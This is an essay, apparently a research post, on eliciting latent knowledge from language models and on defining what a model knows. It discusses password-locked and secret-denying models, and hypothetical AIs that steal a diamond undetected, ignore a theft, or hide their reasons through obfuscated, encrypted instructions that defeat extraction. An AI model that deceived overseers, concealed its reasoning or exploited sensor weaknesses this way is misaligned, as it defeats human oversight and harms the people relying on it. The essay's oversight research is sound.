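If fine-tuning brings out an ability by changing very few parameters, the change has little room to contain the ability itself. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that train only a randomly chosen subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent of it took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits, and a short random-number program can specify which ones to train.

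Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. LoRA, the usual method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter beside each weight matrix. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter has about 2.5 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). TinyLoRA instead builds every adapter from the same few fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients used to combine them. The whole network shares those coefficients, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

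With 13 trained numbers, or 208 bits, a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters scored 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 208 bits account only for the improvement over the model's score before training. Still, 208 bits couldn't store the answers to hundreds of problems, so the improvement must rely on something already in the model.

Morris and colleagues got this result with reinforcement learning, which lets the model try a problem and rewards it if the answer is right. When they trained on worked solutions instead, they needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, probably because the model then also has to imitate the wording of the solutions. So the same ability in the same model may seem to require changing 13 parameters with one method and thousands with another. If we read "could report" as requiring only that a suitable variant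 exists, the smaller number is the right one, and a better method may lower it further.

### How many bits training adds

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model learns in fine-tuning, regardless of the number of parameters. It treats training as a way to send a colleague the answers to n training questions. You both have the questions, the training program and identical copies of the model. You encode each answer using the model's current predictions, so the less the model expected an answer, the more bits it takes. Both copies then train on that answer before you send the next.

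Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the number of bits needed for answer i, and let L<sub>test</sub> be the average number that the final model needs for the answer to a new question. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>) − n × L<sub>test</sub>.

Suppose two models both perform at chance on a set of yes-or-no questions, so each answer takes 1 bit to encode. One model has the relevant ability and needs only ten examples to start using it, after which each answer takes 0.1 bits. Its EDL is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The other has to learn the subject and reaches the same level only after 5,000 examples, so its EDL is 4,500 bits. We could not have told which model had the ability from their scores before training.

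Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. This is an advantage over counting changed parameters, since a model may change many weights to memorise noise.

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example are often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a comparable new ability takes orders of magnitude more bits. In controlled experiments, this pattern depends on whether the model has relevant prior knowledge, which supports the interpretation. One example can be enough when the model has only a few possibilities to choose between. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and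 one example can show which kind of response the user wants.

We can also use the sending procedure to describe the fine-tuned variant. Your colleague already has the questions and the training program, and ends up with the same network as you without receiving any weights. A variant with billions of altered weights may therefore need only a short message. In Demski's terms, we should count the questions and the program as well as the message, since a carefully chosen set of questions can carry information.

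Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL also depends on the training method. Like usable information, it gives little weight to rare facts. Some of the bits may come from learning the format of the answers rather than their content, so they recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can test these methods by hiding something in a model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied models trained to perform a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. In the earlier case of the lost password, fine-tuning may therefore be easier than guessing 128 bits.

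*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a kind of model whose hidden ability is harder to recover, made by circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states on chosen tasks. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering, which adds numbers to the internal states while the model runs, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. Someone who had tried only prompting and steering would have concluded that those models couldn't write the code.

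Other planted secrets are facts, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to act on a fact but deny knowing it when asked. One model gave advice suited to a female user but said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers then tested whether various methods helped another language model guess the secret. The best methods in every setting used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. An opening such as "The user's gender is" takes perhaps 200 bits to specify and requires no access to the model's internals, so the prefilled model is a very close variant of the original. But when a secret has only two possible values, a single correct guess is weak evidence, because random guesses would be right half the time.

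Guessing is less likely to succeed when the fact is a secret word. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers, can sometimes name a word that the other model only hints at. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* were not trained on internal numbers from any fine-tuned model, so they couldn't have learned the word that way. But an oracle might reconstruct the hints from the internal numbers and work out the word from them, as a reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the general problem of oracles rebuilding the surrounding text and answering from it, and also notes that current oracles can be vague or make things up. Li and colleagues' control, a model that sees only the text, would help show whether an oracle was relying on reconstructed text.

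An oracle is also a much larger addition than a probe. It is a copy of the model it reads, with a LoRA adapter trained to do the reading. Under a measure based on description length, the copy adds almost nothing because the original is already there. But the larger of two adapter sizes for Qwen2.5-7B in *How Low Can You Go* has 81 million parameters, or about 1.3 billion bits, which is enough for the adapter to hold a good deal of knowledge itself.

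When an oracle fails to mention something, we can't conclude that the information is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the internal numbers from whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a specially trained model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. They ask with the options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

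### Two facts and their conclusion

Suppose a language model can correctly answer who wrote a certain novel and who that author is married to. It may still get the question "Who is married to the author of this novel?" wrong if it has to reply at once, yet get it right if it writes down the author's name first. A possible reason is that the model has a fixed number of layers for each word. If the layers that look up marriages come before the layer that identifies the author, they can't use the author's name to find the marriage. After writing the name, the model can run through all its layers again with the name as part of its input.

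Whether this model knows the conclusion depends on the variants we allow.

| Variant | Does the model know the conclusion? |
|---|---|
| The unchanged model, answering at once | No |
| A prompt that asks for the author's name before the answer | Yes |
| A program that asks the two questions in turn | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples of writing the author's name first | Yes, if it then works for new novels |
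| A probe that reads the state just after the question | Only if the state already distinguishes the spouse from other people |

Demski's criterion clearly favours "yes". A one-sentence prompt takes a few hundred bits, and writing 30 extra words makes the model run about 30 times as long, which adds only 5 to the logarithm of its running time. The probe may give a different result because it uses only one pass through the network. Fine-tuning on final answers alone would be a poor test, since the model could memorise the couples in the examples.

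*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares philosophical definitions of knowledge that bear on language models. One requires a model that knows a fact to believe everything that follows from it, which brings back logical omniscience. Another requires only that the model probably gets relevant consequences right. Researchers who edit facts in language models already test something like this. For example, if they edit a model to say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, they check whether its answers about his league and country of residence also change.

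A model may answer a combined question correctly by guessing. For example, it could name the most common country of residence for footballers without using the name of the team. Fierro and colleagues describe a control that discards any question the model still answers correctly when a critical part is missing.

Unlike the long simulations we considered earlier, long chains of written reasoning eventually fail because errors accumulate, even though each step adds little running time. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right about 96 per cent of the time after two steps and 94 per cent after three. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it knows the conclusion of two steps but not of three. A program that checked each step could extend the chain, but we would have to count the checking as part of the variant.

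### Why the measures disagree

The number of examples measures how much evidence someone needs to find a variant, while the number of parameters measures how much that variant could contain. Either number can be small when the other is large. Fine-tuning on one example can alter every weight in a network, and finding the right values for 13 parameters may take very many attempts and rewards.

Prompts, like fine-tuning, can supply the knowledge they are meant to elicit. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) claims to prove that, with unlimited computing power, a pre-trained model can approximate its fine-tuned version if the prompt contains the whole fine-tuning dataset. Such a prompt may include everything the model was supposed to have known already. Success with a ten-word prompt is good evidence of prior knowledge, but with a prompt the length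 of a textbook, the model may have learned the answer from the prompt, just as it could from fine-tuning on the textbook.

One working extractor is enough to establish knowledge, so a success usually outweighs a failure when the measures conflict. For example, if a 200-bit prompt that contains no clue to a secret word gets a model to report the word, the model counts as knowing it even if a probe fails to find it.

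### Facts that nobody can check

The researchers had an answer key in all the experiments that test accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues took theirs from a public database, and those who planted secrets knew what they had planted. The probes in *Inside-Out* generalized from questions the models answered correctly to questions they usually got wrong, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn what a model doesn't say. But people know the answers to both kinds of question, so the results can't show whether a probe works like the direct translator or the human simulator.

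Planted secrets come closer to that situation, because researchers can keep the answer from whoever is trying to extract it. But a model may store a fact planted by fine-tuning differently from one it inferred during pre-training, so a method that finds the first kind may miss the second.

The fine-tuning results depend even more directly on human knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its demonstrators. The 13-parameter result needed rewards for correct answers rather than demonstrations, but nobody can give those rewards for questions about undetectable thefts.

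## Using a fact, having access to it, and knowing that one has it

A probe or a prompt can show that a model would report a fact after a small change, but not whether the fact affects what the unchanged model does. Demski's criterion requires the predictor to have access to the fact, but not to use it. The Alignment Research Center's informal idea of knowledge is closer to use. Demski also considers a much stricter condition, that a system must know that it has the knowledge.

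### Facts that improve the forecast

Christiano and colleagues decline to define knowledge, but they list some signs to look for when a reporter gives a wrong answer and someone claims that the predictor knew better. Some signs concern the question. It should plainly be about something in the world whose effects people can observe and roughly understand, and the right and wrong answers should be very different. The AI should also understand how people talk about the subject.

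The other signs concern the predictor's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Some feature of the computation should reliably track the fact, and the loss should be lower because it does. Because of that feature, the predictor's output in this particular case should also score much better than it would have if the wrong answer had been true. Christiano and colleagues don't claim these signs are necessary, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary case. But they think a case that clearly shows all of them is strong evidence against a training method.

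Suppose the vault's predictor has a variable for the diamond's location. On most nights this improves the forecast, because if a thief carries the diamond off in plain view, the camera will show an empty pedestal. On the night of the photograph, the forecast is equally accurate whether the diamond is behind the photograph or in the thief's bag. So the sign about the particular occasion is missing for the diamond's location but present for the photograph, since without the photograph the camera would have shown the theft. If the thief instead uses a screen that later rips, the diamond's absence also affects the forecast, because the camera will show the bare pedestal through the hole.

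The variable has the same value whether or not the screen is going to rip, so it would be strange to say that the predictor's knowledge that the diamond has gone depends on the rip. This is a good reason not to treat the signs as necessary for knowledge, and to give more weight to what a feature tracks across many nights than to its effect on any one night.

Christiano states the idea more briefly in a comment on Demski's proposal. He wants to say that a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently because of that value to get a lower loss. He thinks this demands less of a reporter than Demski's criterion does, because the reporter can leave out facts that the model never uses.

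That is true only if every fact a model uses is also accessible, which depends on what counts as use. Suppose a predictor copies an encrypted message into its forecast. A different message would have produced different encrypted text, and so a different forecast. Copying the text correctly also lowers the loss. So on a loose definition of "use", the predictor uses the contents of a message it cannot feasibly read.

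Christiano probably doesn't mean this, since he also speaks of behaviour that depends on an estimate of X, and the predictor that copies the marks doesn't seem to have an estimate of what the message says. But we then need to explain what makes part of a computation an estimate of the message rather than just of the marks. The obvious answer is that we can easily read the message off it, but that answer relies on access again.

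### Why use might limit the translator's complexity

Christiano hopes that a definition based on use would limit how complicated an honest reporter has to be. Demski objected that ELK would be intractable if the correct translation could be arbitrarily complex. Christiano replied that the translator might grow only in proportion to the predictor.

His reasoning seems to be that if a fact lowers the loss, some part of the predictor has already computed it and passed the result on. A reporter can use that part, which is no more complex than the whole predictor, and then translate the result into human terms. The difficulty of the translation should depend on how complex the human model of the world is. So the reporter would need at most the complexity of the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human model. We can't expect this limit for facts that merely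 follow from the trace, since computing them may take machinery that the predictor doesn't contain.

Christiano says only that there is "some hope" of this, and an example in the 2021 report suggests why it might fail. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who live in the Game of Life and can see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. These people explain changes in the counts by positing objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor, which has no concept of objects, considers possible histories of the individual cells and discards those that don't match the counts.

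To locate an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. The length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the complexity of the people's theory of objects grows more slowly. For an object of a million cells, the translator might need about a million bits. But the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, and the people's theory may be short too. The translator could then be longer than the predictor and the human model combined.

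The object affects this predictor's forecast, because its cells contribute to the counts. We could still say that the predictor uses only facts about cells, and never the fact that an object is present, but this requires a strict reading of "use". On that reading, a predictor that reasoned in terms of atoms might not know anything about diamonds.

### What the system could have taken into account

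Some accessible facts don't affect the forecast. Suppose the video that the predictor receives shows the thief's train ticket for a second, and he puts it away before the period that the predictor has to forecast. A modest program can read the destination from the video. But the journey takes place off camera, so the forecast is the same wherever he is going.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition of belief by Ward and others that is based only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. We can test for such a belief by changing the agent's inputs and watching what it does. But we can't use definitions like this to identify a belief if the agent would act the same way whether it observed that the statement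 was true or false.

The vault's owners would still want to know where the thief is going. Demski distinguishes two dangers, one of which comes from facts that a system has but ignores. In the other, which he calls malign use of latent knowledge, the AI uses a fact that people lack to carry out a plan that gets a high score but is bad for them. In his example, the vault's AI launches itself into space with the diamond, and no sensor detects it. The building looks normal from outside but is empty when someone goes in to fetch the diamond.

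In malign negligence, the AI fails to act on what it knows. A burglar tampers with the sensors undetectably and takes the diamond. The AI understands what is happening but does nothing, because the theft doesn't affect its reward.

Demski says one way to understand negligence is that an AI system shouldn't ignore vital information that it could have taken into account. In principle, the AI could decipher an encrypted warning by trying every key, but that would take so long that nobody would call it negligent for not doing so. "Could" therefore needs a limit, and L-knowledge provides one. If a short, fast extractor can report that the diamond has been stolen, we can attach it to the search procedure and reject any plan after which it reports a theft. A variant of the AI that can report a fact is therefore very close to one that acts on it, and Demski thinks training should encourage the AI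 to behave like the variant that acts on the fact.

People judge each other in much the same way. A night watchman is negligent if he ignores a monitor on his desk, but not if he fails to break a cipher. He is negligent even if he never looked at the monitor, which favours access over use as a test for negligence.

Christiano's definition covers some negligence. In Demski's example, the AI may have to keep track of the burglar to forecast the video, so it uses the fact in one part of its work and ignores it in another. The definition doesn't cover the train ticket. With only a little video, people could watch it and read the ticket for themselves. But if the vault has a thousand cameras, nobody will watch all the video, and the owners would reasonably expect a reporter to mention the ticket.

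### Whether a plan gives away the facts behind it

Demski finds malign use more worrying than negligence and wants a guarantee against it. He defines planning-knowledge of X as the ability to make plans that importantly rely on X. Roughly, if X were different, the AI would take different actions, presumably to achieve similar ends. He conjectures that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed everything the predictor L-knows would reveal every fact the AI's plans importantly rely on.

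Demski doesn't give an argument for the conjecture, but one might go like this:

1. If X were different, the AI would choose different actions.
2. The AI chooses its actions through the computation in its trace, so the trace would also be different.
3. The AI finishes this computation in a realistic time.
4. If a computation that finishes in a realistic time makes the actions depend on X, a short, fast program can work back from the trace to X.
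5. Therefore a short, fast extractor can report X.

Suppose the AI locks the east door if a thief is coming from the east, and the west door if he is coming from the west. An extractor can find out which direction the thief is coming from by checking which door the AI locks. This takes about as much as reading one entry of the trace, so the total might again be around 160.

Step 1 is the definition of planning-knowledge. Step 2 holds if the trace includes all the inputs and random choices, and step 3 is true of any AI that acts in time. Step 4 is doubtful, because many computations are easy to run forwards and hard to reverse. A planner that multiplies two secret primes and acts on the product depends on the primes, but anyone who has only the product must factor it to recover them. In this example, an extractor can still read the primes elsewhere in the trace. Step 4 therefore requires that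 whatever the AI relies on appears in readable form somewhere in the trace.

The conjecture also conflicts with Demski's rule against errors, because an AI may plan around an estimate of X that is sometimes wrong. We would have to relax the rule or restate the conjecture in terms of the AI's estimate.

### A theorem about capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove something similar to the conjecture for general facts about how the world works. They show that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, someone can estimate how likely each action is to have each result by giving the agent different goals and watching its choices. The procedure resembles the extractor for Schnorr's protocol in that it works for every agent that meets their conditions and doesn't require looking inside the agent.

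Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that very simple goals are enough if the agent's choices aren't random. Suppose a door jams 30 per cent of the time, and a perfect planner knows this but we don't. We give the planner a choice between two goals. It succeeds at the first if the door jams the next time it closes, and at the second if the door closes three times in a row without jamming. It must first press one of two buttons to show which goal it will attempt.

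The chance of three clean closings is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34 per cent, so the planner chooses them over the jam. If we require four clean closings, the chance falls to about 24 per cent, and the planner chooses the jam. From these two choices, we can infer that the chance of a jam, p, satisfies (1 − p)<sup>3</sup> ≥ p and (1 − p)<sup>4</sup> ≤ p, so p is between about 27.6 and 31.8 per cent. Goals with longer runs narrow the range further.

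Real agents plan imperfectly, and the theorem allows for some failures. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The procedure recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem is good evidence that what a competent planner depends on can be worked out from its choices. But the probabilities recovered this way are general facts, such as how often a door jams, while Demski's conjecture also covers particular facts, such as where the thief is tonight. The theorem also applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

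Another problem with applying the theorem to the SmartVault is that its search procedure scores plans by how the predicted video looks, which is a goal about observations. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world, but their goals must still be about that state. Even then, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, it may be able to do as well as possible without knowing the underlying world at all. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the SmartVault's plans reveal what happens to the diamond.

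Richens and colleagues say their proof shows only that an agent's choices encode a model of the world. This is a claim about access, and it leaves open whether the agent uses the model to plan or knows what the model contains.

### A planner with a hidden reason

We can test step 4 of the argument with an AI that plans to smuggle the diamond out of the vault. Each night, an accomplice tells it in an encrypted message which of two exits is unguarded. The AI runs an obfuscated program that uses a built-in key to decrypt the message and choose the exit. Suppose the obfuscation hides both the key and the decrypted message. As we saw with one-way functions, a complete trace of an obfuscated program may not be enough to recover the information it used.

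If the program's output is an order to open the unguarded exit, hiding its inner workings doesn't conceal which exit is unguarded. The plan depends on that fact, so an extractor can infer it from which door the AI opens.

But suppose the program instead outputs an encrypted instruction to a courier outside, who has a different key. The instruction depends on which exit is unguarded, so the AI has planning-knowledge of that fact. The instruction looks like random noise to anyone without a key. The AI chooses it quickly, but no known method can recover the fact from the trace in a realistic time. Step 4 therefore fails if "can" means that someone could feasibly find and run the extractor.

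Even this case may not refute the conjecture as Demski states it. L-knowledge requires only that a suitable program exist, and an extractor could contain the accomplice's 128-bit key. The extractor's total would be about 298, as in the earlier example with a stored key. That might count as fairly low, although nobody could find the extractor. The accomplice could get round this by supplying a new program with a new key every night. If we also required one extractor to work on many nights, the conjecture would fail, because an extractor chosen in advance couldn't contain all the keys.

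This example shows that relying on a fact doesn't by itself make the fact accessible, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary plans. The courier will eventually go to one of the exits, and if the AI has to forecast which one, an extractor may be able to read that forecast. Keeping the fact secret would require hiding this part of the computation too. The more a plan depends on forecasting visible events, the more places in the trace the fact might show up.

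Even if the conjecture is true, it may protect people less than Demski hopes. When the vault's AI launches itself into space, its plan relies on some weakness in the sensors, and the AI would act differently without that weakness. But the plan need not rely on the fact that the diamond will be lost. The loss is a consequence of the plan, and the search procedure would choose the same plan if the diamond stayed behind, provided the video looked the same. If the conjecture is true, people could learn about the weakness in the sensors. To find out about the diamond, they might have to work out what the AI was going to do with that weakness, or rely on the predictor having computed the diamond's location while making its prediction.

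### Knowing what one knows

Demski calls his most restrictive condition "knowledge of knowledge". He imagines someone who sincerely believes that water is made of tiny water-demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. He suggests we might say that, at some level, this person knows the chemistry. Some computationally close version of them would probably answer questions as a chemist does. But the person may be unaware of this, and will talk about demons if asked.

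The believer meets the other two conditions. Their expectations about when water boils or what it dissolves depend on something that behaves as the chemistry says, and a small change would let them report it in a chemist's words. But they are not aware that they could give this other account.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a related case in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it believe that miasma, or bad air, does. If ten guests fall ill from a virus after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever causes that pattern of illness. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should not blame miasma. A translator following this approach would look at what the believer's word "demon" tracks, and might translate much of the talk about demons into talk about molecules. The believer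 would not have to know that the translation existed.

Demski nevertheless thinks knowledge of knowledge might be enough to prevent deception. He argues that to deceive you, he would need to know that a computationally close version of himself could tell the truth. This is plausible for an ordinary liar. Someone who took the last biscuit and denies it knows that they could have said "I took it", and the version of them who says so is very close. The believer in water-demons says something false about water without deceiving anyone, because they aren't aware of a truth they are holding back.

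Other definitions of deception don't include this condition. The one in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) refers only to behaviour. One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the first agent doesn't believe it. In the paper's example, an agent can defend or retreat, and its opponent prefers to attack only if the agent is weak. A weak agent that defends to seem strong counts as deceiving its opponent, even if it doesn't know that it could have revealed its weakness.

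Whether Demski's claim is right depends partly on what we mean by deception. His condition better fits the everyday idea of lying. But the broader definition may matter more for safety, because people lose the diamond whether or not the system that misled them knew it could have told the truth.

Knowledge of knowledge is attractive mainly because it might make the correct translation easier to find. Limiting an extractor's length and running time doesn't show where to look for that translation. But if the predictor knows what it knows, its computation may contain a record of which facts it has and where it stores them. A reporter could start from that record instead of searching the whole trace. Demski thinks this could solve the problem of computational complexity entirely, though perhaps only for a form of ELK with weaker guarantees.

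The record's usefulness would depend on its contents. A predictor might correctly represent that a password would make it answer truthfully, without any readable representation of the password. It would know that a close variant could answer truthfully, but people still couldn't build that variant. To limit the search, the predictor has to know how to report the fact, not just that some variant could. Reading the record may also require a translator, so we would need a reason to think the record is easier to interpret than the facts it describes.

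Demski says he has no idea how to formalise this level. Requiring the predictor to L-know that it L-knows X is not enough, because an outside program could report this second fact by running the extractor for X and checking whether it abstains. The believer in water-demons would then pass, because someone else could establish that the believer has access to the chemistry. We want the system itself to represent its access, which again raises the question of what it means for a computation to represent something.

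Christiano thinks that using a fact and knowing that one has it don't imply each other. A model's behaviour may depend on an estimate of X without the model having any introspective knowledge of this, and a person may know that they remember an old telephone number but never use it. The table compares the three conditions in the cases above, assuming that the system has no self-knowledge beyond what each case describes.

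| Fact and system | Does the system use it? | Could a close variant report it? | Does the system know that it could? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The destination on the thief's ticket, for the predictor | No | Yes | No |
| The screen that will later rip, for a predictor with a readable variable for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The unguarded exit, for the AI that sends encrypted instructions | Yes | Only if the variant may contain a key that nobody can find | No |
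| The contents of an encrypted message, for a predictor that copies the marks | Only on a loose reading | Not without the key | No |
| The chemistry of water, for the believer in water-demons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who took the last biscuit, for the person who took it and denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
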